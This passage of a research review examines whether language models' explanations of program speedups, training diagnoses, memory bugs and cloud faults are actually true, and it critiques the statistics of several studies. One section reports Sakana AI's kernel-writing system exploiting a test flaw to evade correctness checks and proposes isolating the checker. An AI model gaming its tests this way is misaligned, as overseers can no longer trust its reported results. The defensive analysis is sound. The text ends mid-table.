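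Chacón Sartori ran each configuration 20 times. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8%, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.8% × √(2/20), or about 0.25%. A speedup of 1.27% would be about five times as large, which is hard to attribute to chance even though it is the best of ten rounds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5%, the standard error is about 1.6% and the speedup could easily be chance. He does not report how much his timings varied, so we can't tell which case applies. The 3mm figure may be too optimistic as a guide, since that test runs for about two minutes and shorter programs tend to be noisier.

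More repetitions don't remove an error that all the runs share. For example, adding a hint can change where the program's code sits in memory, which can affect its speed even if the hint does nothing useful. All 20 runs would include the same effect. A researcher can control for this with software that repeatedly rearranges the program's code and data in memory while it runs. That would show whether the hint itself helps, though not whether it helps by reducing cache misses.

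Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, found that many published speedups were not statistically significant when retested. They took 1,538 programming tasks, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one, and ran both versions 30 times. Only 94 of the faster versions (6.11%) were significantly faster. They found two reasons besides noise. In a sample of 308 versions that were not significantly faster, 99 had no meaningful change (one, for example, only reordered some conditions), and 209 had a plausible improvement that the test inputs were not demanding enough to reveal. Le and colleagues recommend comparing the full sets of timings with a statistical test. Chacón Sartori reports such a test for the difference between his two tasks but not for any individual speedup.

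This also affects the headline figure of 72%. The definition of ActSR includes no minimum improvement. If any decrease in the average time counts, a hint that does nothing will succeed about half the time, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. Averaging over more runs makes the differences smaller but does not change that rate. He does not report the success rate of randomly chosen hints for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 72% is due to skill.

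### Longer histories and longer reasoning

Chacón Sartori also varied how many earlier rounds the model could see while it worked on the compiler task. Average ActSR was highest with five rounds of history, at 33.3%, and fell to 20.0% with ten. Results differed widely between programs. When the history grew from five rounds to ten, ActSR fell from 50% to 0% on heat-3d but rose from 0% to 40% on gemm.

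He concludes that the models are "one-shot reasoners", which apply what they learned in training and don't improve with more feedback. His evidence is weak. Average ActSR was higher with five rounds than with three, so some extra history helped, and results for the two programs he describes in detail changed in opposite directions.

The larger problem is that even the best of these averages is less than half the headline 72%, and he does not explain the difference. The test seems to have used fewer programs. Ten programs with ten rounds each would give an average in whole percentages, not 33.3%. Three programs would fit well. If heat-3d and gemm scored 50% and 0% with five rounds of history, a third program at 50% would bring the average to exactly 33.3%. But if those three did equally badly in the main experiment, the other seven would have needed to average about 89% for the overall figure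 to reach 72%. The test may instead have used a stricter definition of success, such as beating the best result so far. Either way, the 72% depends heavily on choices that the article does not describe.

In another test, Chacón Sartori let the models reason longer before answering, using Claude Opus 4.5's extended thinking and GPT-5.2's high-effort setting. The share of mismatches between action and explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs did not run any faster. The standard setting produced the highest speedup despite having the most mismatches, and extended thinking performed worst even though it had the fewest. He suggests that longer reasoning makes a model more cautious and so less likely to act on uncertain hypotheses.

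If the finding holds, anyone who picks a model by its speedups alone would pick the one whose explanations match its results least often. But he does not give the number of rounds behind the percentages. If each percentage came from a single run of ten rounds, mismatches fell from five to two, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The speedups may also have differed by less than the noise in the timings.

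### What the ten units were

Chacón Sartori compared the two tasks with a Mann–Whitney test, which takes every pairing of a value from one group with a value from the other and counts how often the first is larger. The count, U, was 100, with p < 0.0001. Two groups of ten allow 100 comparisons, so they give U = 100 when every compiler value is larger than every tuning value. The reported p-value fits groups of this size, for which the exact value is about 0.00001.

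He does not say what the ten values in each group were. For the compiler task, they were presumably the gaps for the ten programs. The tuning task has only one network and one set of images, so its ten values most likely come from the ten rounds. The rates of 60% and 90% would match a single run in which the action succeeded in six rounds and the hypothesis in nine.

That would weaken the result considerably. The test assumes independent values, but in a run like this each round depends on the ones before it. In the clipping case, for example, the model was reacting to its own earlier switch to SGD. The tuning gap would also rest on a difference of only three rounds. If the hypothesis alone succeeded in three rounds and the action alone in none, the split would be only as lopsided as three coin tosses that all land the same way, which happens a quarter of the time. The two tasks could still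 differ, because the compiler gap is large and covers ten programs, but "grounded without success" would describe only one training run.

If the ten values came from ten separate tuning runs instead, the evidence would be stronger, though with the temperature at 0 the model might have made much the same choices each time. The raw data should show whether the runs were separate, and Chacón Sartori states that the experimental data, code and analysis scripts are public on GitHub as mrl-framework. No other group appears to have published a replication of either experiment.

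### Related results

Later studies have tested parts of his account on other tasks, including the assumption that direct measurements lead to correct diagnoses. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that tunes reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding good answers. Even recent models often misread the measurements. They consistently confused the clipping that limits how much an update can change the model with the clipping that concerns the length of its answers. The developers had to add written descriptions of 12 measurements to the agent's instructions. An ASR of 90% may therefore depend on the measurements being as familiar as an image classifier's loss, which many textbooks explain.

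*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as tuners on 30 machine-learning projects. After a first run with standard settings, each model had five chances to change them, and only the last result counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, beating the standard settings on 76.7% of the projects, while random search did so on 48.9%. The compiler experiment lacks this kind of baseline. On the five computer-vision projects, ten of the 12 models had a negative average score, meaning they made results worse on balance. A success rate of 60% in tuning an image classifier may therefore reflect how hard such tuning is, regardless of what the model can observe.

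The study does not score explanations, so it can't confirm or refute the gap, but it does bear on the claim about one-shot reasoners. The models did worse when Huai and colleagues withheld the intermediate results, so the models must have been making some use of that feedback. They did not use it steadily, since later changes often brought no further improvement or lost earlier gains.

The closest parallel to the tuning result comes from chemistry. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), a model has to identify which of 20 known mechanisms drives a simulated reaction. In each of five rounds, it chooses the starting concentrations for an experiment and learns how well each mechanism fits the results so far. Two other language models then grade its written reasoning on four steps: updating its beliefs, distinguishing the remaining hypotheses, designing an experiment to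 separate them, and predicting the result under each hypothesis.

The weaker of the ten models often did well on the first two steps and worse on the last two. They could read the evidence but had trouble using it to design a useful experiment, much as Claude Opus 4.5 could diagnose unstable training without fixing it. The stronger models did well on all four steps. Every model received the same kind of feedback, so the difference between them cannot come from observability and probably comes from ability. Kuroki and colleagues also compared the grades with the judgements of two researchers with chemistry expertise. The agreement was good enough to support the grades for prediction but was less consistent for experiment design, so those grades are less reliable.

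## Checking explanations of program speed against hardware

Program speed suits these tests because it can be measured with a clock, but establishing why a program got faster is much harder. A modern processor works on many instructions at once and fills waiting time with other work, so an operation that looks slow may add nothing to the running time. If a number takes 200 clock cycles to arrive from slow memory, but the processor has 200 cycles of other work to do meanwhile, avoiding the delay won't speed up the program.

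Most recent studies use graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of copies of a small program, called a kernel, side by side.

### What performance counters measure

The usual evidence comes from hardware performance counters, circuits that count events such as cache misses while a program runs. Each counter gives a total, which does not show which line of code caused the events or whether they delayed anything. A profiler, the software that collects the counts, may not be able to collect them all at once. *KEET* (Davis, Rydzy and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, runs a kernel several times and takes different measurements on each pass. Two numbers in the same profiler report may therefore come from different runs.

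To find a bottleneck, someone has to combine the counts. Filipovič, Hozzová and colleagues (2021), in *Using hardware performance counters to speed up autotuning convergence on GPUs*, do this with fixed formulas. Their software tries out many versions of a kernel and uses the counters to choose which version to try next. It calculates how far reading from the GPU's main memory limits a kernel as

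b = R/(R + W) × U/10

Here R and W are the numbers of reads and writes, and U rates how busy the memory is from 0 to 10. With three million reads, one million writes and a U of 8, b is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that reading takes up all the memory's capacity. The formula assumes that a read and a write use the same amount of that capacity. Using b to choose the next version also assumes that a busy component limits the program's speed.

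An example from the same article shows how the second assumption can fail. The kernel calculates the electrical potential at many points around a molecule, and the programmer can choose how many points each thread (a running copy of the kernel) handles. With one point per thread, the kernel was slow and one of the GPU's caches was very busy, at 9 out of 10. With eight points, the kernel was much faster, at 1,497 microseconds, but the cache's load was still 9. With 16 points, the load fell but the kernel was no faster. With 32, the load was only 3 and the kernel took 1,531 microseconds, slightly longer than with eight. Someone who compared only one point with 32 could therefore have mistaken the cache for the bottleneck.

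Counters can also be misleading. Filipovič and colleagues found that counters sometimes showed heavy use of the floating-point units, which do arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, for a kernel that only rearranges a table of numbers and does no such arithmetic. They say that either these counters are unreliable or their own understanding of them is incomplete, and they estimate the load from instruction counts instead. An explanation based on the original counter would have matched the measurement but been wrong. Counters are still useful for finding faster programs, since the counter-guided search consistently beat random search.

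### Predicting operations without running the code

One way to get a clearer correct answer to check against is to ask about something easier to measure than a cause. *Counting Without Running* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2025) asks models how many floating-point operations a kernel will perform. Its benchmark, GPUFLOPBench, has 577 kernels. The model sees the source code, the command-line inputs and the compile and launch settings, but cannot run the kernel. It predicts separate counts for single precision (32-bit numbers) and double precision (64-bit numbers), and explains each. The researchers compare its predictions with counts from NVIDIA's profiler.

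Bolet and colleagues call 204 of the kernels easy, because a reader can work out the operations from the source code. The other 373 have features that can hide operations or make them hard to count, such as division, calls to outside libraries, or branches that depend on data in memory. They tested three small OpenAI models and asked each about every kernel three times. The newest, GPT-5-mini, always identified which kinds of operation an easy kernel used, and its counts were nearly exact. It also did well on many hard kernels. Its typical error was about 5% on one group of these, where branches that depended on data were the only possible source of hidden operations.

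The models did poorly on kernels that contained division. NVIDIA's chips use a single-precision instruction to help carry out double-precision division, so the profiler counts single-precision operations that appear nowhere in the source code. Of the 50 kernels that used both kinds of operation, 48 contained division. GPT-5-mini and the slightly older o3-mini typically predicted no single-precision operations for these kernels, and their predictions were off by an average factor of about three million. The error is this large mostly because the models missed one fact about how the hardware divides, and when a model predicts zero, the error grows with the true count.

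The oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, had a much smaller error on these single-precision counts, mostly because it counted double-precision operations as single-precision ones. Judging by this error alone, a reader might have thought the model had accounted for the hidden operations. The written explanations could reveal the mistake, but Bolet and colleagues used them only to inspect how models reached their answers and did not score them.

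GPUFLOPBench therefore tests a prediction that an explanation of speed might depend on, not the explanation itself. A kernel that spends its time waiting for memory can be slow even if it performs very few operations. The model also can't see the compiled code or all the data, so it may fail on some hard kernels because it lacks evidence. The scores are old, since the newest of the three models came out in August 2025.

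### Tracing a delay to its source

Profilers can also record *stalls*, moments when an instruction has to wait. Stalls show where a kernel waits, but often not which earlier instruction is responsible. *LEO* (Xia and Mellor-Crummey, 2026) presents a tool that looks for the cause by working backwards through the compiled code. If a multiplication is waiting for a number, LEO finds the instruction that fetches the number, then the one that calculates its address, and so on. It discards links that cannot explain the wait, such as a fetch that had enough time to finish. It then attributes a share of the wait to each remaining instruction, with larger shares for those that are less efficient or closer to the stalled instruction.

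In a simulation of particle transport, for example, LEO traced a stalled multiplication in one file through a second file to a memory fetch in a third. This chain accounted for 19.8% of the stalled time on an NVIDIA chip. After Xia and Mellor-Crummey changed the code involved, the program ran 1.51 times as fast.

Anyone can check in the compiled code whether one instruction needs the result of another. How much delay each instruction causes is less certain, because LEO uses a rule of thumb to divide the delay among them. A stall also may not slow the program if the GPU has other threads to run, and of the NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips in the study, only AMD's provide enough data to tell. Xia and Mellor-Crummey acknowledge that they test whether the diagnoses are useful and don't verify that every one is causally correct. They made small edits to the code LEO had identified as the cause of delays,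 and measured average speedups of 1.73 to 1.82 times on the three makers' chips.

One of their cases shows why a speedup is weak evidence for a diagnosis. LEO gave a different cause for the same kernel's slowness on each of three chips. According to LEO, each multiplication on the NVIDIA chip had to wait for the one before, the AMD chip had run short of registers, its fastest storage, and the Intel chip was waiting for shared memory. The same edit, which calculates some values in advance and keeps them in registers, made the kernel 3.66 times as fast on the NVIDIA chip, 2.51 times on the AMD chip and 10.32 times on the Intel chip. Because the edit was the same on all three, it would have worked just as well if LEO had mixed up the diagnoses.

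Xia and Mellor-Crummey didn't count a lack of speedup against LEO either. When an edit barely helped one kernel on the NVIDIA and AMD chips, they concluded that LEO had correctly found a bottleneck with little room for improvement. They may be right, but measuring speed can't test the diagnosis if a speedup and the lack of one both count as support.

### Why a useful explanation may be false

Davis and colleagues built KEET, a tool in which language models explain a kernel's performance. The models read the kernel's code and write hypotheses, then study the profiler's output and write a report. An optional reviewer, also a language model, compares the hypotheses with the report and marks each one as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. This is not independent verification, because the reviewer relies on a report that other language models wrote.

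Davis and colleagues judge the reports by giving them to another model, gpt-oss-120b, and measuring how well it does two tasks. In the first, the model answers 20 multiple-choice questions that people wrote for each kernel. It averaged 82% with KEET's reports and 79% with just the code and raw profiling data. In the second, the model tries to make the kernel faster. One of the two versions of KEET led to the highest speedup for eight of the 11 kernels.

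This shows that the reports are helpful, but not that they are true. The second model can follow a report's suggested edits without relying on its diagnosis. For one kernel, a KEET report led to a speedup of 14.0 times, against 12.4 for the best alternative. The winning version used larger groups of threads, a different memory layout, a smaller grid and an earlier memory fetch. Because these four changes were made together, we can't tell from the speedup which of the problems in the report had mattered. A true explanation can also be useless if nobody can fix the problem it identifies. The multiple-choice questions come closer to testing truth because they have known answers, but a report could raise the score on them just by presenting the profiler's figures more clearly.

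### Giving models more or less profiling data

If a model bases its diagnosis on measurements, changing those measurements should affect its work. Xia and Mellor-Crummey tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 kernels, keeping the best of five attempts for each kernel.

| What the model received | Output that compiled | Average speedup | Kernels made slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 37% | 1.13× | 1 |
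| Code and raw stall counts | 76% | 1.08× | 5 |
| Code and LEO's analysis | 100% | 1.29× | 0 |

Raw stall counts helped the model write code that compiled, but the code was often slow. One kernel ran at about a third of its original speed. With LEO's analysis, the model did better on every measure. Part of that advantage may come from producing working code at all, because the model never did so for five kernels when given only the code. Xia and Mellor-Crummey did not test a false analysis that used the same format but identified the wrong instructions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the analysis being right.

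Selecting relevant profiling data seems to matter more than having a lot of it. In *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts*, Han, Guo and colleagues (2026) classify a kernel's bottleneck by fixed thresholds, then show the model only the few measurements relevant to that bottleneck. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the original kernel on 80% of 100 tasks with the selected data, 73% with all the data and 69% with none. The figures for OpenAI's o4-mini were 94%, 94% and 90%, so both models could evidently speed up most kernels without profiling data. Davis and colleagues also found that KEET did best with only some of the available profiles, about four of 48 for one program and 16 of 75 for another.

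Zaeed, Islam and Inđić (2025), in *OPAL*, report a much stronger dependence on profiling data. GPT-4o suggested no optimisations when they uploaded the code alone, but when they added a summary from even one source of profiling data, its suggestions reduced average running times by 1.2% to 64.9%. Differences in the models or the instructions may explain why Han and colleagues' result was different.

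In *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization*, Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2025) trained two models to call tools while they reason, then removed one tool at a time. Without the tool that compiles, checks and times a new version, the models sometimes submitted code that was wrong or did not compile. Removing any other tool, including the one that reports on register use, made little difference, possibly because the remaining tools made up for the missing one. The models' frequent use of diagnostic tools is not evidence that they needed them, since the larger model's training gave a small reward for using as many of the available tools as possible.

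### Speed without a correct reason

A model can speed up programs without receiving any information about causes. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) built ComPilot, a system in which a model proposes ways to reorganise the loops in a program. The only feedback it receives is whether the compiler could apply the change safely and, if so, how much faster or slower the program ran. They tested ComPilot on all 30 programs in PolyBench, the collection that Chacón Sartori drew on, at five data sizes each. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, programs typically ran 2.66 times as fast as the unoptimised originals after 30 different proposals.

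Nearly two thirds of the model's proposals were invalid or would have changed what the program calculates. They did little harm because the compiler rejected them and ComPilot kept the fastest version that worked. When Merouani and colleagues withheld all feedback, the model still achieved a speedup of 2.01 times, so its training accounted for much of the gain. Giving it the processor type and cache sizes made no significant difference.

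ComPilot also asks the model to give its reasoning before each proposal. When Merouani and colleagues dropped this requirement, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well in single runs, while GPT-4o's speedups fell by about 11%. Writing out reasons may help some models search, but the system doesn't check whether the reasons are true. Merouani and colleagues suggest adding performance counters to the feedback, so that a model could reason about why a change worked.

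### Testing a claimed cause

Zaeed and colleagues also profile the program again after the edit, to see whether the bottleneck the model named has shrunk. In one kernel, the model marked certain data as not overlapping in memory, which allows the compiler to reorder memory accesses. Stalls recorded at one line fell from 45,387 to 22,642. This drop is not strong confirmation, because the kernel also took about 45% less time, and a profiler that samples at regular intervals records fewer stalls in a shorter run. Relative to running time, the stalls fell by only about 9%. The average number of thread groups ready to run at any moment rose from 0.16 to 0.40, which is better evidence because a shorter run does not by itself change this average.

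A proper test has to separate the claimed cause from the edit's other effects. Suppose a model claims that vectorisation will speed up a program by reducing cache misses. Before the program runs, the model should record a prediction, such as that the number of misses will fall by at least 20% and running time by at least 5%. The prediction should use the number of misses rather than the miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on how often the program reads memory. The jacobi-2d result relies on the miss rate.

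The researcher then prepares the original program, the vectorised one, and a control with a change that should do nothing, such as a few extra instructions that never run. These instructions move the rest of the code in memory, which can change its speed. If the control is 1% faster than the original, a 1% gain in the vectorised program is only weak evidence that vectorisation helped.

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed why this precaution matters. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, they found that irrelevant details could determine whether a stronger compiler setting seemed to speed a program up or slow it down. These details included the order in which the compiler's tools joined the program's files and the amount of text in the settings that the operating system passes to every program, which can include the user's name. None of the 133 research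 papers they surveyed had dealt with this problem adequately. They recommended varying such details at random between runs and testing a suspected cause by changing it directly.

The researcher should run the three versions many times in random order. If she ran all the originals first, a processor that slows down as it heats up would make the later versions look worse. She should also collect the counts in separate runs from the timings, because profiling can slow a program down. Xia and Mellor-Crummey put the slowdown at roughly 10% on AMD's GPUs.

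Next, she removes the alleged cause. One way is to use data small enough to fit in the cache, and repeat the calculation so that the total work stays the same. Vectorisation then has hardly any cache misses to cut. The times below are invented to show what she might find.

| | Large data, many misses | Small data, hardly any misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 ms | 60 ms |
| Vectorised, if it helps only by cutting misses | 90 ms | 60 ms |
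| Vectorised, if it helps only in some other way | 90 ms | 50 ms |

If the gain disappears with the small data, the model's explanation has passed a demanding test. If the gain remains, that is evidence against the explanation but does not disprove it, because the gain could have different causes at the two sizes. Vectorisation also speeds up arithmetic, but with large data the processor may do that arithmetic while it waits for memory. If the miss counts for the large data did not fall, vectorisation cannot have helped by reducing misses.

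Finally, she measures rival causes, such as instruction count, prefetcher activity and clock speed. If the vectorised program has fewer misses but also executes half as many instructions, she should try to reduce the misses another way, such as by processing the data in smaller blocks, and see whether that alone saves as much time.

Curtsinger and Berger (2015) turned this kind of intervention into a general tool called *Coz*. Programmers can't simply make one line of a program faster to see what would happen, so Coz slows down everything else. In this method, called causal profiling, Coz briefly pauses the other threads whenever the chosen line runs, then accounts for the pauses when it calculates the effect on the whole program. In the database program SQLite, Coz identified a few tiny functions that an ordinary profiler put at 0.15% of the running time. Changing how SQLite called these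 functions made it about 25% faster. Coz measures how much a line matters but doesn't identify which part of the hardware is responsible, so it could not settle the question about cache misses by itself.

### Keeping the checker out of the model's reach

These checks assume that the measurements are accurate, but a model rewarded for speed may find a way to earn the reward without making the code faster. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels and appeared to achieve very large speedups. Outside users soon found that one of the kernels was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the check for correct results. An explanation of such a speedup could be fluent, detailed and consistent with the recorded times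 even though the code was no faster.

A weak test can produce the same result without any exploitation. In one variant of ComPilot, the model rewrote the program itself, and Merouani and colleagues checked only that the new program's output matched the original's on a standard input. On random inputs, 17.6% of the programs that had passed this check and run faster gave wrong results.

Restricting what the model can edit is a sensible start. Nichols and colleagues let their models change only a marked part of the program and did not let them run general commands. But Sakana AI's case shows that a kernel may be able to exploit a test just by running inside it. The test should keep the timer and the correct answers in a separate process that the kernel can't reach, and use new random inputs after the model has submitted its code. The model's prediction should also be stored where the model can't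 edit it after seeing the counters.

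## Structured explanations that can be checked claim by claim

A model's explanation may contain five or six claims in one fluent paragraph, and a reader who finds it convincing rarely checks each one. If the model has to fill in fixed fields instead, a researcher can test the claim in each field separately.

A minimal record needs five fields. The table shows them for the tuning round where Claude Opus 4.5 turned on gradient clipping. Chacón Sartori reports no prediction for that round, so the last two entries are invented.

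| Field | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The gradient spiked after the switch to SGD, and the loss now varies more between batches. | Look at the training log. |
| Suspected cause | A few very large gradients are pushing the parameters too far. | Limit the gradients, change nothing else, and see whether the loss settles. |
| Action | Clip gradients at 1.0. | Look at the settings of the next run. |
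| Predicted change | The variation between batches falls by at least 30%, and the validation loss falls below 0.70. | Compare with the next run. |
| Result that would refute the cause | Clipping shrinks the large gradients, but the loss varies as much as before. | Compare with the next run. |

The validation loss rose, so half of this prediction would have failed. The observation would still have been correct, and if the loss had become steadier at a worse level, the suspected cause might have been correct too. A single verdict on the whole hypothesis can't show which parts were correct.

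### An auditor for explanations of memory bugs

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software security. Its system, VERA, audits language models' explanations of memory bugs in C and C++ programs. A program in these languages reserves a block of memory, accesses it through a pointer (a variable that holds the block's address), and has to free the block after use. Attackers often exploit mistakes in this sequence.

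VERA's rules treat a block of memory as being in one of three states: null (the program has not allocated it yet), allocated or freed. Allocating and freeing the block change its state. If two pointers hold the same address, they are aliases and must have the same state. Each bug then has an exact definition:

- In a use-after-free, the program accesses a block that it has already freed.
- In a double free, it frees a block that it has already freed.
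- In a memory leak, it loses the last pointer to a block that is still allocated.

Hu and colleagues also cover null pointers and resources, such as open files, that a program fails to release.

Their main example is a function that removes an entry from a program's store of recent data. In outline, it does four things:

1. It finds the entry and calls another function, `cache_remove`, which deletes the entry's key from an index. An outdated comment beside the call wrongly states that this removes the entry itself.
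2. It lowers the count of how many parts of the program still need the entry.
3. If the count is now zero, it frees the entry.
4. It writes the entry's name to a log.

When the count reaches zero, step 4 reads memory that step 3 has just freed. A model that explained the code in free prose correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment and wrongly claimed that `cache_remove` frees the entry and that step 2 then reads the freed memory. A programmer who trusted this explanation might move step 2 ahead of the call and leave the real bug in place. A second model, acting as a judge, relied on the same comment and missed the error.

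With VERA, the model has to fill in a record with four blocks. For this function, the blocks contain the following:

1. **Scope** lists the pointers, their starting states and the operations on them. The model lists a free inside `cache_remove` that does not exist, and omits both the real freeing in step 3 and the read in step 4.
2. **Trace** gives the operations in order, the path through the code on which each occurs, and the resulting states. Here the entry changes from allocated to freed at `cache_remove`.
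3. **Rules** states which kinds of bug the model has identified, in this case a use-after-free.
4. **Verdict** states that the code is vulnerable.

The verdict is right and follows from the trace, but the scope and the trace contain errors that a program can find by comparing the record with the source code. VERA detects the omitted operations, and it rejects the change to "freed" because nothing in the code shows that `cache_remove` frees anything.

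VERA runs eight checks, one for each type of failure that Hu and colleagues define. Six rely mainly on fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same record. The other two use a language model because they require judgement about meaning.

| Failure | Example | Method | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The model overlooks a pointer. | Fixed rules | 53–68% |
| External assumption | It infers from a comment that a function frees memory. | Language model | 20–100% |
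| State transition error | It puts two operations in the wrong order. | Fixed rules | 100% |
| Alias error | It marks one pointer as freed but treats its alias as safe. | Language model | 17–100% |
| Incomplete trace | It skips a free between two steps. | Fixed rules | 59–71% |
| Fabricated path | It relies on a branch that does not exist. | Fixed rules | 100% |
| Dead code | It relies on code that can never run. | Fixed rules | 44–91% |
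| Inconsistent verdict | It identifies a bug but concludes that the code is safe. | Fixed rules, with a language model for the written rationale | 100% |

### Testing the auditor with planted errors

The last column comes from mutation testing, which programmers normally use to see whether their tests catch bugs. Nobody has a list of all the reasoning errors in a set of explanations, so Hu and colleagues took records in which VERA had found no serious error, planted one known error in each (by deleting a step or reversing the verdict, for example), and counted how often the relevant check caught it. The ranges cover five kinds of planted error and, for the two checks that use a language model, three models. The fixed rules had a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

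Some of the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The check for fabricated paths only detects steps that refer to a path the record never declares, so a record passes if the model declares a non-existent branch and then refers to it consistently. Most of the planted errors were references to undeclared paths, which this check can hardly miss.

To address the objection that the planted errors suit their rules, Hu and colleagues had three language models list the flaws in 3,000 unaltered records, without giving them the eight error types. All but 21 of the 41,365 flaws fitted one of the types. This shows that the types cover the flaws the models listed, but it does not show that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

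Hu and colleagues also tried using a language model for all eight checks. GPT-4.1 caught at most half of the state transition errors. Mistral Large did better than the fixed rules on scope errors and incomplete traces, catching 94–100% of them with almost no false alarms, but it raised false alarms in up to 26% of cases when checking paths. In their discussion, they put VERA's own success rate on incomplete traces at 91.5%, but their detailed results show 59–71%.

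### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Hu and colleagues first looked at explanations in free prose. Two security experts read what four models wrote about 64 pairs of functions, each pairing a function that had a use-after-free bug with its repaired version. The models' verdicts were correct 46–60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models identified the right kind of bug in only 3–16% of the faulty functions. Between 19% and 34% of the responses relied on claims that could not be confirmed from the code. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 called one function safe because of an "accepted kernel convention" about how other code would call it.

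Hu and colleagues write in their summary of this audit that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed results do not include that figure. The closest is 61%, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong when it cited outside knowledge such as earlier bug reports. It cited such knowledge in 44% of its responses, and the other three models almost never did.

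The larger experiment with VERA gives clearer evidence that a correct verdict was no sign of better reasoning. Six models filled in about 1,600 records each, covering all five kinds of bug. VERA found an inconsistent verdict in 64% of the records with a correct verdict and 59% of those with an incorrect one. The rates were 51% and 48% for scope errors, and 39% in both groups for state transition errors.

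This is less surprising if many of the correct verdicts were lucky guesses. On unreleased resources, the models flagged 75% of the faulty functions but also 73% of the safe ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, but its reasons will be no better than when it is wrong. Repeating the comparison on code where models are right 90% of the time would be useful.

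Hu and colleagues also report that when VERA's fixed rules found an error, a language model that judged a free-prose explanation as a whole failed to report one 86.8% of the time. They describe this as VERA exposing 87% of the reasoning errors that ordinary judges miss, which is a different quantity. No person had established which explanations were really flawed, so the figure measures the judge's disagreement with VERA, not its true error rate. The judge also read prose that the model had written separately from the record, and the prose may not have contained the same error. The figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's data on how often VERA and the judge agreed, which imply a miss rate of at most 78% for any of the three judge models. Hu and colleagues may have counted individual errors instead of whole explanations.

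VERA's fixed rules independently verify the model's claims by comparing them with the source code. But VERA never runs the code, so a clean record shows only that the explanation agrees with itself and with the part of the program the model saw. To find out whether the bug is real, a researcher would have to run the program with a tool that detects accesses to freed memory.

### Diagnosing faults in cloud systems

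Large online services consist of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can set off alarms in several others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can trace such alarms to their source, using 300 recorded faults from two demonstration systems. Engineers had caused the faults deliberately, so the true causes were known.

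The model received the alarms and either a map of the system or tools for exploring that map. It then submitted three ranked hypotheses, each of which had to give the fault's location and type, the path by which it had spread, and a justification. Riddell and colleagues tested six open models in up to three ways each: answering in one go, investigating step by step, or making a plan first. They ran 48,000 diagnoses in total.

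The models did poorly. The best one, Qwen 3 32B, included the correct place and kind of fault among its three hypotheses for at most 36% of the faults in the smaller system and 9% in the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%.

Because each part of the answer had its own field, a program could check the path against the map and the fault against the record. The results for the smaller system, with models working step by step, show how far the two can diverge:

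| Model | At least one valid path | Correct fault among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 73% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 2% | 29% |

The two models found the correct fault about equally often, but Qwen's account of how it had spread almost always included connections that did not exist. A valid path shows only that a fault could have spread that way. In the larger system, Llama again gave a valid path for 73% of the faults but found the correct fault for only 1.7%.

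Riddell and colleagues also read samples of the reasoning that led to these answers and noted what went wrong. They revised their categories of failure over seven rounds, ending with 16.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence; causes placed after their effects; unsupported causal claims; insufficient evidence; fixing on one hypothesis too early; invalid inference; self-contradiction |
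| Specific to diagnosis | Misread measurements; blaming the component that reported the problem; blaming one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out; arbitrary choice of evidence |
| Procedural | Failure to update a belief; treating imagined tool results as real; excessive speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 traces. Each trace contained an average of 4.6 types of failure when the model answered in one go, 5.1 when it worked step by step and 4.8 when it planned first. The most common failures were general ones within a single hypothesis, such as fabricated or insufficient evidence. Arithmetic errors were rare.

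Fixing on one hypothesis too early, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. When any of these failures was present, the model was at least 45% less likely to have found the correct fault. This link may be partly an artefact of the labelling by GPT-5, whose instructions refer to the true cause as background information. GPT-5 was instructed not to mark a failure merely because an answer was wrong, but if it had access to the true causes, it may still have marked failures more readily in wrong answers. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled traces and report an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This supports the labels in general, but it would not rule out the bias if the reviewers also knew the true causes.

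The models were small or medium-sized and date from 2024 and 2025, so current models probably make fewer of these errors. The error categories should remain applicable for longer than the measured error rates.

### Labelling free reasoning afterwards

Researchers can also let the model reason in any form and sort its text into claims later. Ríos-García and colleagues did this with three models working as scientific agents. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, on tasks that included the ion identification described earlier, and analysed the reasoning in a sample of several hundred traces.

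Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in two passes. In the first, it marked where the agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, received evidence, made a judgement or committed to an answer. In the second, it linked these steps, for example connecting a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed, or a hypothesis to the one that replaced it. The result is a graph of steps joined by arrows, which a program can search for patterns. If a piece of evidence has no arrow to any later step, the program counts it as ignored.

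| Pattern in the trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
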